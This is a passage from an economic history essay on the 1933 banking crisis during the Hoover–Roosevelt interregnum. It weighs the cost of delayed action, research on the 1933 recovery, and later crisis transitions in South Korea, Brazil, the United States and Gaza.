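The public withdrew $1.78 billion between 8 February and 8 March, $1.55 billion of it after 22 February. An order stopping withdrawals in the week after Michigan's closure would have prevented most of them. But people had returned two-thirds of the money by 29 March, and by late July less currency was in circulation than at the start of the year.

The lasting losses came from the banks that did not reopen. On 12 April, when the government finished its first round of licensing, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed. Most of them had been losing money on their loans for years, so few can have become insolvent because of three weeks of political deadlock.

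Delay did change who bore the losses, though. The insolvent bank in the earlier example has $85 to meet $100 of claims. If it closes at once, every depositor can get 85 cents on the dollar. If some depositors first withdraw $40 in full, the bank has $45 left for $60 of claims, and everyone else gets 75 cents. The total loss is still $15 if the bank can sell its loans without a further discount, but the remaining depositors bear all of it. Measuring how much money shifted between depositors in this way would require bank-by-bank records of withdrawals in the last weeks.

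The effect on output is even harder to measure. Industrial production, the output of factories and mines, fell by roughly half between 1929 and March 1933, and wholesale prices fell by about 40 per cent, according to the American Economic Association. But the monthly figure for March covers the end of Hoover's term, the national bank holiday and more than two weeks in which banks were reopening, so monthly data cannot isolate the effect of three days of delay on production, or separate the effect of the deadlock from that of bad banks.

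### Was a recovery already under way in 1932?

Hoover's defenders also point to a lost recovery, which they say began in the summer of 1932 and was cut short by fear of Roosevelt. But *Inflation Expectations and Recovery from the Depression in 1933* (Jalil and Rua, 2015) notes that the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, puts the bottom of the slump in March 1933. By that dating, the improvement in the summer of 1932 interrupted the slump but did not end it.

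Expectations about policy can plausibly stop a recovery. Jalil and Rua (2016), in *Inflation Expectations in the Recovery from the Great Depression*, think this happened in the autumn of 1933, when officials hinted that they no longer needed inflation and production fell for four months. For Hoover's version to be right, however, businesses in late 1932 must have expected something alarming from Roosevelt, and the financial press did not. The *Economist* reported in October that no well-informed man on Wall Street expected the election to make much real difference to business. After the election, it doubted that Roosevelt's measures would be very different from Hoover's.

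Currency and share-price data also show no sign that the election had frightened people. Currency in circulation stayed between $5.30 billion and $5.38 billion throughout January, about what it had been a year earlier. Share prices were less volatile after the election than before it. By Silber's figures, the standard deviation of daily returns on the Dow Jones index was 3.45 per cent from January 1932 to the election and 2.48 per cent from then until 3 March. The banks were also in trouble before the election, since Nevada started a twelve-day bank holiday on 1 November.

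The best evidence for Hoover's side points to waiting rather than fear. On 11 February the *Economist* wrote that the market had "tacitly suspended action and judgment" until Roosevelt took office and declared his policies. Waiting would also explain why share prices were calm. A firm that delays ordering machinery for four months harms the firm that makes it, so the long wait probably reduced output somewhat. That is a much smaller claim than saying the interregnum destroyed a recovery, and nobody has a figure for the lost output.

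### A joint holiday on 3 March

If Hoover had signed a proclamation on Thursday night with Roosevelt's approval, the banks would have stayed shut on Friday, and the New York Fed would almost certainly have kept the $200 million or more in gold it lost that day. Some of this gold only moved to other Reserve Banks, and Americans soon returned much of the rest.

Foreign central banks mostly kept their gold, which they had bought at $20.67 an ounce. Within a year the official price was $35. Their earmarked gold in New York rose by $93 million between 1 March and the close of business on 3 March, and that increase was worth $157 million at the later price. Because of the delay, foreign holders made a profit of up to $64 million that the US government could have made itself, one of the few costs of the last days that can be measured in dollars.

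The output lost has an upper limit. Suppose the whole spring recovery had started *s* months earlier, with production rising from *Y*₀ to *Y*₁ at the same pace as it actually did and then levelling off. The extra output would have been

*s* × (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀).

Industrial production rose by 57 per cent between March and July. If the same rise had begun three days earlier, or about a tenth of a month, the country would have gained about 6 per cent of one month's output at the March level (0.1 × 57 = 5.7), which is less than two days' production.

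Even this is generous, because the officials were not ready to reopen the banks. Dighe's *Saving Private Capitalism* quotes Walter Wyatt as saying that the incoming administration apparently had no plans for the banking system. It took four days of conferences to produce a bill. If the banks had closed on Friday, that work might have started sooner, but the bill would still have had to wait for a new president and a new Congress.

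Roosevelt would have given up almost nothing by joining Hoover in a proclamation, except a clean break with him. Roosevelt's own proclamation also stopped gold payments, and a joint one would have left him just as free to devalue later. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, whom Dighe cites, thought the declaration of the holiday itself lifted the public's mood, and Hoover's name on the order might have reduced that effect. The reduction can't be measured, but people brought their money back a week later, after a review of the banks and a radio address that Roosevelt could have given anyway.

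### An order by Hoover alone

Hoover could have proclaimed a bank holiday on his own on Thursday night. This would have provided most of the benefit of a joint holiday, keeping nearly as much gold in New York, without committing Roosevelt to anything or requiring either man to endorse the other's programme. The extra legal risk was probably small, since Roosevelt had made it fairly clear that he would not oppose a proclamation.

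The effects of an earlier order are much less certain. If Hoover had closed every bank around 22 February, he could have prevented up to $1.55 billion of withdrawals. Dighe points out that a national closure also could not have set off runs in neighbouring states, as the governors' closures did.

But Hoover had no good way to reopen the banks, because the powers and emergency currency that Congress approved in March did not yet exist. The country might have gone three weeks without normal banking rather than one. Shops and employers would have had to manage without cheques throughout, which could easily have done more harm than withdrawals that people reversed within a month or two.

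### An inauguration on 20 January

If the Twentieth Amendment's inauguration date had applied in 1933, Roosevelt would have taken office 43 days earlier, three and a half weeks before Michigan closed its banks. Holders of dollars were worried about Roosevelt's intentions, and he would have been the president dealing with the panic.

The same formula gives an upper limit for the gain. Forty-three days are 1.4 months, and 1.4 × 57 is about 80. So if all the improvement between March and July had come six weeks sooner, the country would have gained about four-fifths of a month's industrial output at the March level. That would have been substantial, but there are several reasons to expect a smaller gain.

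Even if Roosevelt had cooperated with Hoover, Detroit's banks would have been short of money. To fill the gap at the Union Guardian Trust, Roosevelt would have needed Henry Ford's help or a law letting the RFC buy bank shares. In March, Congress passed and Roosevelt signed such a law, the Emergency Banking Act, within nine hours, with only seven senators opposed. Congress moved so quickly because every bank in the country was shut, and it might have taken weeks over the same bill in January.

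If the inauguration had been on 20 January instead of 4 March, people who feared a devaluation would still have bought gold before it. The run would probably have been milder, because the banks were still open in January and the dollar was strong, but Roosevelt would have had less time to prepare for it. He had barely started looking for a Treasury secretary in mid-January. Edwards finds that even from March to June, his decisions about the dollar were mostly reactions to events.

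If Roosevelt had worked with Hoover, New York's gold emergency would probably have been smaller, or at least dealt with in a day. There is much less reason to think that he would have saved the Detroit banks or prevented the state bank holidays. He would have lost six weeks of preparation, which he did not use very well, and perhaps the sense of emergency that made Congress so cooperative.

### A pledge in February

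A promise to keep gold at $20.67 an ounce might have slowed the loss of gold, though it could not have repaired the banks. With more gold in New York, the Federal Reserve might not have needed the city's banks to shut on 4 March.

People might not have believed the promise. In early February the *Economist* considered Roosevelt already "amply committed", by his party's platform and his own speeches, against tampering with the currency. Both it and *Business Week* thought the United States was very unlikely to leave the gold standard. A run on the dollar was still possible, because even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of leaving was enough to make gold a good purchase. A pledge therefore had to convince people that leaving was practically impossible, which is difficult for any politician.

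Roosevelt could not speak for Congress either. According to the *Economist*, many new members, particularly from the West, had won votes by promising to inflate the currency. Members were getting dozens of letters a day supporting Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit whose Sunday radio sermons called for doubling the dollar price of gold. Anyone who followed this would have known that Congress might overturn a president's promise before the end of spring.

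So a pledge would probably have reduced the loss of gold, perhaps by a lot, but it is doubtful that it would have kept the banks open. Roosevelt would have had to either give up his freedom to devalue, raise prices and borrow heavily, or break his word within a few months. The value of this freedom depends on what caused the recovery.

### Why did production rise so fast?

Industrial production grew at its fastest rate on record in the four months after March 1933. By July the economy had recovered what it had lost in two years of the Depression, according to *Recovery from the Great Depression* (Hausman, Rhode and Wieland, 2016).

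| Measure | Change from March to July 1933 |
|---|---|
| Industrial production | up 57 per cent |
| Department store sales | up nearly 20 per cent |
| Farm prices | up 40 per cent |
| Wholesale prices | up 14 per cent |
| Consumer prices | up 4 per cent |

The quantity of money hardly grew in this period, so people must have been spending the money they had more quickly. One explanation is that they had started to expect inflation. The real interest rate, *r*, which is what a loan costs after allowing for changes in prices, is roughly

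*r* = *i* − *π*ᵉ,

where *i* is the interest rate on the loan and *π*ᵉ is expected inflation. Suppose a shopkeeper can borrow at 2 per cent for a year. If he expects prices to fall by 10 per cent, the real rate is 12 per cent, and he would be foolish to borrow to fill his shelves. If he expects prices to rise by 5 per cent, the real rate is −3 per cent, and he should buy now. Short-term interest rates were already close to zero in 1933, so the Federal Reserve could do little more by cutting them. A change in expected prices could still make borrowing much cheaper.

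Eggertsson (2008) argues in *Great Expectations and the End of the Depression* that Roosevelt changed expectations by breaking with the rules Hoover had followed. Roosevelt left the gold standard, announced that he would raise prices to their level before the Depression, and ran deficits. The deficits made the announcement believable, because a government with large dollar debts benefits when prices rise. Eggertsson tested the argument in a mathematical model of the economy from 1929 to 1937, in which households and firms act according to the policies they expect later. In the model, the change of policy accounts for 79 per cent of the recovery in output between 1933 and 1937. Hoover's February letter had asked Roosevelt to rule out all three policies.

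The 79 per cent figure depends on the model being right about how people form expectations and respond to them. *Great Apprehensions, Prolonged Depression*, a reply in Econ Journal Watch, rejects Eggertsson's account as "wrong on several counts", including his claim that the recovery came from Roosevelt breaking with Hoover's dogmas. The timing is also a problem for Eggertsson, because one of Roosevelt's first acts was to push a bill through Congress to cut federal spending by $500 million, as Hoover would have wanted. If there was a new policy regime, it started in April rather than on inauguration day.

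Jalil and Rua also point out that Eggertsson gave little direct evidence that people expected inflation. Earlier statistical estimates conflicted. For the second quarter of 1933, two models implied that people expected prices to fall at more than 10 per cent a year, while two others implied expected rises of 6 or 12 per cent. Jalil and Rua therefore turned to what people wrote at the time. Five big newspapers printed 340 articles mentioning inflation in March and 1,247 in April. Five business forecasters, who had no common method, all predicted inflation by the end of May.

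They then picked five days between April and July when newspapers carried surprising news that made inflation more likely. The first was 19 April, when Roosevelt took the country off gold and promised to raise prices. On average, share prices rose about 5 per cent on these days and the dollar fell about 2 per cent.

To estimate the effect on output, Jalil and Rua extended a statistical model by the economist Ben Bernanke that predicts each month's industrial growth from changes in the money supply and from bank and business failures. They added a variable for April to July. Monthly growth in that period was 7 percentage points higher than the model would otherwise predict. Over four months this adds up to 50 per cent, or 88 per cent of the actual rise. When they replaced changes in the money supply with unexpected price changes, the four-month total fell to 27 per cent, or about 48 per cent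 of the rise.

That is a wide range, and at both ends the added variable picks up anything unusual about those four months, whether or not it had to do with inflation. For example, banks were reopening, and production was rebounding from a month in which the whole banking system had shut. Bernanke's measures of failures allow for some of this but perhaps not all. Sinha (2015), commenting on the paper, suggested checking the result with models that track how output responds over time, and paying more attention to people's expectations about output as well as prices.

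Jalil and Rua's comparison with other countries can also be read in two ways. League of Nations figures show that in the four months after leaving gold, production rose by almost 70 per cent in the United States and 9 per cent in Britain, but fell slightly in the average country. They conclude that the promise of higher prices mattered more than the devaluation. But the United States was also unusual in having just closed and reopened its banks.

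### How did devaluation help farmers?

A cheaper dollar affected farmers directly, regardless of what anyone expected. World markets set the price of cotton, so a bale that fetched £10 in Liverpool was worth $34.70 on 3 March, when the pound stood at $3.47. By 12 June the pound was at $4.18 and the same bale was worth $41.80, while the farmer's mortgage was unchanged in dollars.

Hausman and colleagues tested this with daily prices. Between noon on 18 April and noon on 20 April, the dollar fell by slightly more than 10 per cent against the pound, and most crop prices rose by about as much. Wheat rose less than other crops because it had just rained in the wheat states. The pound price of cotton in Liverpool barely moved, and neither did the American prices of hogs, steers and lambs, which farmers did not sell abroad. It is hard to explain this pattern without the devaluation.

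Farmers spent the money. In the study, states where the share of people living on farms was one standard deviation higher had an extra 20 to 34 percentage points of growth in new car sales between the winter and autumn of 1933. The effect was strongest in counties where farmers were deepest in debt.

But city families had to pay more for food and cotton, so the gain to farmers was partly a transfer from everyone else. That transfer could raise total spending only if indebted farmers spent more of an extra dollar than the people who lost it. Hausman and colleagues built a model on that assumption and estimated that the transfer explains 25 to 50 per cent of the spring's growth. They warned that the model was simple and the range only a rough indication. In the published version, Hausman, Rhode and Wieland (2019) say more cautiously that farmers accounted for "a substantial portion" of the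 growth.

These percentages cannot be added to Eggertsson's or to Jalil and Rua's. The three studies cover different periods, and a farmer may have bought a car in June both because cotton prices had risen and because he expected cars to cost more by Christmas. The farm study has the firmest evidence for cause and effect and is the most directly relevant to Hoover's request, because if Roosevelt had kept gold at $20.67, the dollar would not have fallen and the price of cotton would not have jumped.

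### Did the bank holiday or the new policy lift share prices?

If reopening the banks revived the economy, then Roosevelt's freedom to devalue mattered less, and a February pledge would have done less harm, than these studies imply. The stock market offers a partial test, because the dollar's devaluation began five weeks after the banks reopened.

The New York Stock Exchange closed after trading on 3 March and reopened on the 15th, two days after the first banks. The Dow Jones index rose by 15.34 per cent between the two dates. Silber checked whether this could have been ordinary volatility. The usual daily movement since the election was 2.48 per cent, and there would normally have been eight trading days in that period. Random daily movements partly cancel out, so their combined size grows with the square root of the number of days, and a typical movement over eight days would be 2.48 ×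 √8, or 7.0 per cent. The actual rise, expressed as a logarithmic return to match the daily figure, was 14.27 per cent, about twice the typical movement. A movement that large happens by chance roughly one time in twenty.

Wigmore and the economist Peter Temin took the opposite view in 1990. In passages that Silber quotes, they wrote that markets were "quiet and little changed" in Roosevelt's first month, and that shares rose only after his commitment to inflation became clear. Silber rightly objects that they ignored the jump on 15 March, which is a large omission.

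The departure from gold in April also mattered, as Temin and Wigmore argued. An index of 90 leading shares rose by about 17 per cent between 3 and 15 March, by Silber's figures, and by another 17 per cent on 19 and 20 April, by Jalil and Rua's. Investors seem to have valued the rescue of the banks and the departure from gold about equally. Edwards, also using daily data, found that the events around leaving gold moved prices significantly before any extra money had reached the economy.

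The March jump, too, reflected more than banking news. Investors had also learned of the spending cuts and of plans to legalise and tax beer. The *Chicago Tribune* wrote that they expected prices to rise, and *Business Week* had just described the new emergency currency as inflationary. Some investors may already have been betting on April's policy. Because the market was closed from 4 to 14 March, we cannot use prices to separate their reactions to the holiday, the new law and the radio address.

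The return of currency is better evidence that the holiday worked, because someone who expects inflation has no reason to put cash back in a bank. People returned $1.18 billion in March, before Roosevelt had promised to raise prices. The holiday and the review ended the bank run without a devaluation, but the boom in production that followed is much easier to explain with one.

### Would a pledge have stopped Roosevelt?

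Roosevelt could have given Hoover the pledge and then broken it. He had endorsed "sound money" in his campaign, but he left gold in April anyway, and share prices soared.

A February pledge to stay on gold would have been a worse promise to break, though. Roosevelt would have been asking people to keep their savings in dollars during a panic because he had given his word, and those who trusted him would have lost money eight weeks later. He would then have needed the same people to believe a new promise to raise prices, on which the recovery partly depended. Leaving gold would also have been harder in practice. When Roosevelt did so in April, the gold controls he had imposed during the bank holiday were already in place. If the pledge had worked and the banks had stayed open, there would have been no such controls, and the first hint that he was changing his mind would have started another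 run.

Even if Roosevelt had sincerely pledged to stay on gold, Congress might soon have forced him off it. Edwards describes the departure from gold as a response to demands for inflation in Congress, and the farm bill that gave Roosevelt power to devalue passed by 64 votes to 21 in the Senate and 307 to 86 in the House. The pledge therefore looks less dangerous, but also less useful, because anyone deciding in February whether to buy gold could also have judged how much support inflation had in Congress.

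By the lower of Jalil and Rua's estimates, the new policy raised industrial production by 27 per cent by July. If a pledge had only a one-in-four chance of blocking that policy, the expected loss for July alone would still be about 7 per cent of a month's production at the March level. To justify that loss, the pledge would have had to prevent lasting damage on a similar scale. It might have kept some gold in New York, but most of the currency came back anyway, and no promise about gold could have saved most of the banks that stayed shut.

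Roosevelt did not make this calculation, and the studies that now support him had not yet been written. He kept a choice open without knowing that he would use it, which was sensible when he knew so little about what would happen that spring. That reasoning justifies his refusal to commit himself on gold, inflation and borrowing, but not on the date of a special session, the secrecy of RFC loans or the closing of the banks on a Friday rather than a Monday, because commitments on those matters would not have limited his options in April.

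## How have later transfers of power handled a crisis?

The states ratified the Twentieth Amendment on 23 January 1933, but under its fifth section the new dates for terms of office took effect only on 15 October. Its only effect on Roosevelt was to shorten his first term by 43 days. Several governments have since had to manage a crisis during a change of leader, and some outgoing presidents got the cooperation that Hoover wanted.

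### What the law now provides

The Twentieth Amendment starts a presidential term on 20 January and a new Congress on 3 January, according to the Reagan Library. The interregnum now lasts 73 to 79 days, depending on the election date.

The new date for Congress gets less attention, but it would have been useful in 1933. Hoover faced a lame-duck Congress until he left office. A modern president spends his last 17 days with the newly elected Congress, so a president-elect who needs a vote before the inauguration can ask his party's new members for it, as Barack Obama did in January 2009.

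The Presidential Transition Act of 1963 pays for a president-elect's offices and staff and helps his advisers get briefings and security clearances. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transition Act* explains that until 2008–09 most of this help came after the election, and that Congress has since also paid for preparation beforehand. According to *Senate Report 118-313*, Congress has amended the act seven times.

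After an election, transition services used to begin only when the head of the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs federal buildings, recognised an apparent winner. The National Task Force on Election Crises (2024) notes that in 2000, when George W. Bush and Al Gore disputed the result in Florida, the GSA released nothing until 13 December, which left Bush 38 days before his inauguration. Under an amendment of December 2022, if there is no clear winner five days after the election, all the remaining candidates get transition services until one emerges, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Advocating for essential transition reforms*.

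None of these laws addresses the problem Hoover and Roosevelt had. A president-elect still cannot sign an order, and he has no duty to announce a policy, endorse his predecessor's or send anyone to a meeting. He can also refuse the help these laws offer, as Donald Trump's team did in 2024 when it turned down the GSA's money and offices.

Roosevelt refused Hoover's main requests because he disagreed with them or doubted that they would work, and a paid staff would not have changed his mind. Better briefings might still have taught his advisers more about Detroit's banks, and Woodin could have spent some weeks with the Treasury's files if Roosevelt had chosen him sooner.

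### South Korea, December 1997

South Korea's 1997 crisis worked like a bank run on the whole country. Its banks had borrowed dollars from foreign banks for short periods and lent the money for longer. When the foreign banks stopped renewing the loans that autumn, South Korea's central bank supplied dollars to repay them, and by late November it had only about $7 billion left that it could use. President Kim Young-sam asked for help from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends foreign currency to governments that accept its conditions.

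South Korea was due to elect a new president on 18 December 1997, and he would take office on 25 February. The new president would therefore have to carry out most of any agreement with the IMF. On 4 December the IMF approved a loan of about $21 billion in return for high interest rates, a tight budget and the closure of failing banks. It made $5.6 billion available immediately and scheduled the next $3.6 billion for election day (IMF 1997).

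All three main candidates said they supported the programme. But on 11 December, according to an IMF timeline, one of them, the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung, said he might renegotiate it. Two days later the outgoing president summoned the candidates and got all three to sign a promise to comply.

Kim Young-sam told Bill Clinton about the signatures by telephone the same morning (still the evening of 12 December in Washington). The White House's *Telcon with Kim Young-sam, President of the Republic of Korea* (1997) records that Clinton called this great news and expected it to have "a great impact with the markets in the next few days". Kim was less hopeful, saying the first payment was too small and Korea needed the rest sooner. Clinton worried that paying early would make investors think the original programme was inadequate.

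The figures below come from a history of the crisis published by the World Bank. Usable reserves are the dollars that the central bank could pay out.

| Date in 1997 | Won per dollar | Usable reserves ($ billion) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | 1,170 | 6.69 | |
| 5 December | – | 11.06 | The first IMF money has arrived. |
| 12 December | 1,738 | – | Kim Dae-jung has talked of renegotiating. |
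| 15 December | – | 6.44 | The candidates signed two days earlier. |
| 17 December | 1,406 | – | |
| 18 December | – | 3.94 | Kim Dae-jung wins the election. |
| 24 December | 1,965 | – | Korea and its lenders announce a new plan. |
| 26 December | 1,850 | 8.76 | |
| 31 December | 1,415 | 8.87 | |

For a few days, Clinton seemed to be right. The won recovered a good deal between 12 and 17 December. But the government also let it float freely on the 16th and raised the legal limit on interest rates, so the signatures may not have caused much of the recovery. Meanwhile, foreign banks kept collecting their loans. Korea lost $2.5 billion of usable reserves in the three days to 18 December, and at that rate the remaining $3.94 billion would have lasted less than five days.

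The candidates' signatures could do little to stop foreign banks from withdrawing their money. For a Tokyo bank with a loan falling due, the concern was whether Korea would still have dollars the next week, which depended on what the other banks did. Even if it trusted all three candidates completely, it had good reason to take its money out before the others did, like any depositor in a bank run.

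After his victory, Kim Dae-jung promised to respect the IMF agreement, then spoke again of renegotiating it. According to the White House's *Telcon with Korean President-elect Kim Dae-jung* (1997), Clinton called to congratulate him, told him that his talk of renegotiating had hurt the markets, and asked him to clarify his position before they closed that day. Kim explained that he had meant only the IMF's quarterly reviews. On the Saturday he met the outgoing president, and Business Standard reported that both men restated their support for the IMF's terms, but the won kept falling.

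The next step was much closer to what Hoover had asked for in 1932. The outgoing government and advisers to the president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, formed a joint committee to run economic policy, and it negotiated a stronger programme. Lee Kyung-shik, the central bank governor, and Lim Chang-yuel, the finance minister, both served the outgoing president, but they told the IMF in *Korea Letter of Intent, December 24, 1997* (Lee and Lim, 1997) that the new measures had the "full support" of the incoming government's economic team. Kim's advisers took part so that foreigners would treat their presence as a commitment, the reaction Roosevelt had feared.

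The lenders also provided money. The IMF announced on 24 December that it would bring forward a $2 billion payment, and that the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank would pay out $5 billion that week (IMF 1997). Thirteen governments were prepared to release another $8 billion if private banks stopped withdrawing. The New York Fed had asked six American banks on 22 December to renew their loans, without success. It asked again on the 24th, after the governments had agreed to press their own banks, and this time the banks consented. By the end of the month, banks in several countries had postponed repayment of about $15 billion.

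The IMF evaluated its own conduct some years later and called 24 December the turning point. It blamed the failure of the first programme on a shortage of money, but also thought that Kim Dae-jung's firm commitment had been critical to restoring confidence. Both judgments are probably right, since his promises alone had failed to restore confidence for most of a week, but foreign banks would have been foolish to postpone their claims until the spring if he might reject the whole arrangement after taking office in February.

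### Why Kim Dae-jung cooperated

Kim Dae-jung had less choice than Roosevelt about cooperating with the outgoing president, because Korea was likely to default between his election and his inauguration, and only foreigners could lend him the dollars to prevent it. He also had less to fear from sharing responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Incoming Leader Calling Shots in S. Korea’s ‘Two-Headed Presidency’* reported early in 1998 that he was already running the country. The outgoing president's approval rating had dropped below 10 per cent, and the intelligence service reported to the president-elect. The two men met weekly and posed for photographs.

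In Korea, the president-elect's team took charge and the outgoing government signed the legal documents, an arrangement Hoover never considered. When Korea sent a delegation to New York in January 1998 to negotiate with its creditors, the head of the joint committee led it, although Kim Young-sam was still president.

Kim Dae-jung also cooperated with his predecessor but still blamed him. His incoming government had agreed to investigate the outgoing president and his senior officials over the crisis and to prosecute anyone who had broken the law.

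Korea still had a severe recession under the joint programme. Output fell by 6.7 per cent in 1998 before growing by 10.9 per cent the next year. The IMF's evaluation also found that the policies relied too much on high interest rates at first and kept them up somewhat too long. The case also shows the risk of committing early, since the programme the candidates signed on 13 December was obsolete by the 24th.

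### Brazil, 2002

In Brazil in 2002, investors feared the next president's policies, as holders of dollars had in 1933. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the candidate of the left-wing Workers' Party, led the polls for the October election, and investors thought he might stop paying the government's debts. The winner would take office on 1 January 2003.

Investors' fear of default made default more likely. When they sold reais, they pushed up the dollar, which increased what the government owed on the bonds linked to it, about 30 per cent of the total. If a government owes 100 reais, 30 of them linked to the dollar, and the dollar becomes 60 per cent more expensive, the linked part grows to 48 and the total to 118 without any new borrowing. Partly for this reason, net public debt rose from 53.3 to 58.6 per cent of national output in the first half of 2002.

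The outgoing president, Fernando Henrique Cardoso, agreed a $30 billion loan with the IMF in August. Horst Köhler, the head of the IMF, announced that Brazil would get 80 per cent of it during 2003, under Cardoso's successor. In return, the government had to keep a primary surplus (tax revenue minus all spending except interest) of at least 3.75 per cent of national output. Under the schedule in IMF (2002), Brazil would receive about $3 billion immediately, another $3 billion before the end of the year and the rest in four instalments, each dependent on a review.

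Lula could refuse these terms, but he would then lose about $24 billion. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that Armínio Fraga, who ran the central bank, said the agreement did not restrict a new president's policies. This was true, although the agreement made some policies much more expensive. When Hoover made his request in February 1933, he offered nothing that Roosevelt would lose by declining.

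The finance minister, Pedro Malan, urged all the candidates to endorse the loan publicly. The IMF did not demand a formal commitment, according to Inter Press Service (2002), because it was satisfied with their statements of support. Those statements were fairly loose. VOA's *Brazil's Cardoso, Presidential Candidates Meet on IMF Loan* (2002) reports that when Cardoso saw the four main candidates one by one on 19 August, Lula promised to honour contracts and keep inflation down but did not mention the loan. He also gave a "sacred" pledge to start changing economic policy on his first day. Ciro Gomes, who was second in the polls, wanted to read the documents first. Anthony Garotinho denounced the agreement, and only José Serra, the government's candidate, praised it.

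Ten days later the outgoing government sent the IMF its formal request. The Government of Brazil's *Letter of Intent, Memorandum of Economic Policies, and Technical Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) calls the programme a "bridge to the new administration" and states that the leading candidates had committed to its core elements. Lula or Gomes may have said more in private, or in the days between. But on the public evidence, the letter presented a general promise of prudence as an endorsement. An outgoing government that needs a commitment is inclined to find one, which is also why Hoover and Mills heard more agreement than Roosevelt gave in November 1932.

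According to a later IMF account, Köhler thought in September that the candidates' commitment had already helped confidence. If so, the effect was brief. On 25 September MercoPress (2002) reported that the real had lost 15 per cent that month. Brazil's risk premium, the extra interest it had to offer above the American government's rate, stood at 21.95 percentage points. By October, according to the IMF, the premium had reached 24 points and the currency had depreciated by 60 per cent since April.

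Both improved in the last two months of the year. The IMF credited the incoming administration's commitment to sound policies and better conditions abroad. A São Paulo economist quoted by MercoPress had predicted in September that tension would ease only when the winner named his economic team and programme. In December the IMF welcomed the new team but still described market conditions as difficult. Lula's government soon raised its primary surplus target to 4.25 per cent, more than the loan required.

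Brazil is a better test than Korea of what a promise can do, because it never came close to running out of foreign currency. Its reserves were $37.8 billion at the end of the year. A candidate's loose promise, backed by a very large loan, did not stop the fall in September. The winner's appointments and firmer commitments probably did much to reverse it over a period of weeks.

### The American bank rescue of 2008–09

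Obama won the presidency on 4 November 2008, seven weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Bush had called a summit of twenty leading economies in Washington for 14 and 15 November. Obama stayed away, saying that the country had only one president at a time, and sent Madeleine Albright, a former secretary of state, and Jim Leach, a former Republican congressman, to meet the delegations. Roosevelt had taken a similar position on the World Economic Conference, but he had refused to send anyone.

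In December 2008, General Motors and Chrysler were about to run out of cash. A bill to lend to them failed in the Senate on 11 December, and eight days later Bush announced up to $17.4 billion of loans from the $700 billion fund that Congress had created in October to rescue the banks. The companies had to prove by 31 March 2009 that they could survive, or repay the money. Bush therefore kept them operating for about ten weeks into Obama's term without deciding their future. Obama rejected both companies' plans on 30 March, then took each of them through bankruptcy with further government loans.

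Bush could spend only half of the rescue fund without going back to Congress, and by mid-December the Treasury had allocated all of that half. To release the other $350 billion, the president had to notify Congress, which then had 15 days to object. Obama wanted the money ready when he took office, so Bush sent the notice at Obama's request on 12 January 2009. Obama's advisers wrote to congressional leaders with promises about how he would use the fund, including help for homeowners facing foreclosure, and Obama lobbied senators himself. On 15 January the Senate voted 52 to 42 against blocking the money.

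Mills and Woodin had failed to arrange a trade like this on 2 March 1933. Bush took the legal step that only he could take, while Obama gave political support and accepted responsibility for the result. It helped that they agreed on the main point, as Obama had voted for the fund as a senator. Unlike Hoover, Bush also had a recent law that plainly allowed the request. Obama's choice for Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, was running the New York Fed and had worked on the bank rescues with Bush's officials all autumn.

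The vote in January saved the new administration from having to ask for $350 billion in its first week, but releasing the money did not calm investors or show which banks were sound. American share prices kept falling until 9 March, seven weeks after the inauguration. That spring the government examined the 19 largest banks and published how much capital each would need in a worse recession, which did more to settle doubts about them than releasing the money had.

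### A late start in 2020

Donald Trump disputed the result of the election of 3 November 2020, and the General Services Administration did not recognise Joe Biden as the apparent winner until 23 November. Until then, Biden's advisers could not hold formal meetings with the federal officials who were about to start distributing Covid-19 vaccines. The delay took up 20 of the 78 days between the election and the inauguration, at a time when Covid-19 deaths were rising quickly.

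The harm from this delay is hard to identify. Vaccination started slowly and fell well short of the government's target of 20 million people by the end of December, but Trump's administration was in charge and already had all the information that Biden's team lacked. The three lost weeks more likely affected how well prepared Biden's team was in January. Even after recognition, Biden complained in late December that political appointees at the Defense Department and the budget office were still obstructing his team.

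The 2022 amendment would have given Biden access after five days, so it should prevent most delays of this kind. It would have made no difference in 1932, when nobody disputed the result.

### Gaza, January 2025

Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in Gaza on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump succeeded Biden. Biden had published the outline of the deal in May 2024. In the final days his negotiator, Brett McGurk, worked in Qatar alongside Steve Witkoff, whom Trump had chosen as his envoy to the Middle East. Witkoff also went to Israel to press the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

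Neither side could rely on Biden alone, because nearly all of the agreement would be carried out under Trump. Witkoff's presence indicated that Trump wanted the deal and was willing to take it over. Witkoff could tell Netanyahu what the next president would expect, even though he had no official authority. Roosevelt could have used Woodin or Moley in the same way.

The inauguration also gave the negotiators a deadline, since Trump had threatened severe consequences if Hamas still held its hostages by then. The deadline seems to have hurried two reluctant parties towards an agreement they had been avoiding for months, though the war had also changed greatly since May and Hamas was much weaker. In 1933, by contrast, knowing the inauguration date encouraged people to withdraw their gold before it.

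The ceasefire began on 19 January. During the six-week first phase, Hamas was to release 33 hostages in exchange for Palestinian prisoners. The two sides left the terms of the second phase for later talks but never agreed on them, and Israel resumed large-scale attacks on 18 March. The two American teams' joint effort achieved the part of the deal they had settled before the handover.

### Does an advance commitment calm a crisis?

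In Korea and Brazil, candidates made commitments before the election, but the crisis got worse afterwards in both countries. Clinton and Köhler both expected more from these commitments than they got. The crises might have been even worse without them, and officials in each country tried several measures at once, so these cases don't prove that the commitments were useless. They are evidence, though, against the view that a statement from the right person is enough to end a panic.

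Roosevelt in February 1933 was in a stronger position than those candidates because he had already won and his party would control Congress. The closest comparison to depositors who doubted their banks is the foreign banks in Kim Dae-jung's case. The promise Kim made after his victory did not persuade them to wait, because it brought in no dollars. This supports Roosevelt's view that "mere statements" would not stop withdrawals.

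Brazil is the better comparison for the people who were buying gold, because they feared the incoming president's policy, as investors later feared Lula's. Lula eventually convinced investors, but he needed about two months and had to name people the markets trusted, then act as he had promised. Roosevelt had two weeks, and Carter Glass, the appointee most likely to reassure holders of dollars, had just turned him down. If Roosevelt had made a pledge on gold, people would have had little time to see whether he would keep it.

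The cases suggest that the joint bank holiday officials proposed on 2 March had a better chance of success. Korea's joint committee, Bush's request to Congress and the talks in Qatar each concerned a specific action to be taken within days. In each, the outgoing side had the legal power to act, the incoming side gave assurance that the action would survive the handover, and both agreed on the immediate aim. Roosevelt and Mills agreed that night that the banks should close, so most of these conditions were met.

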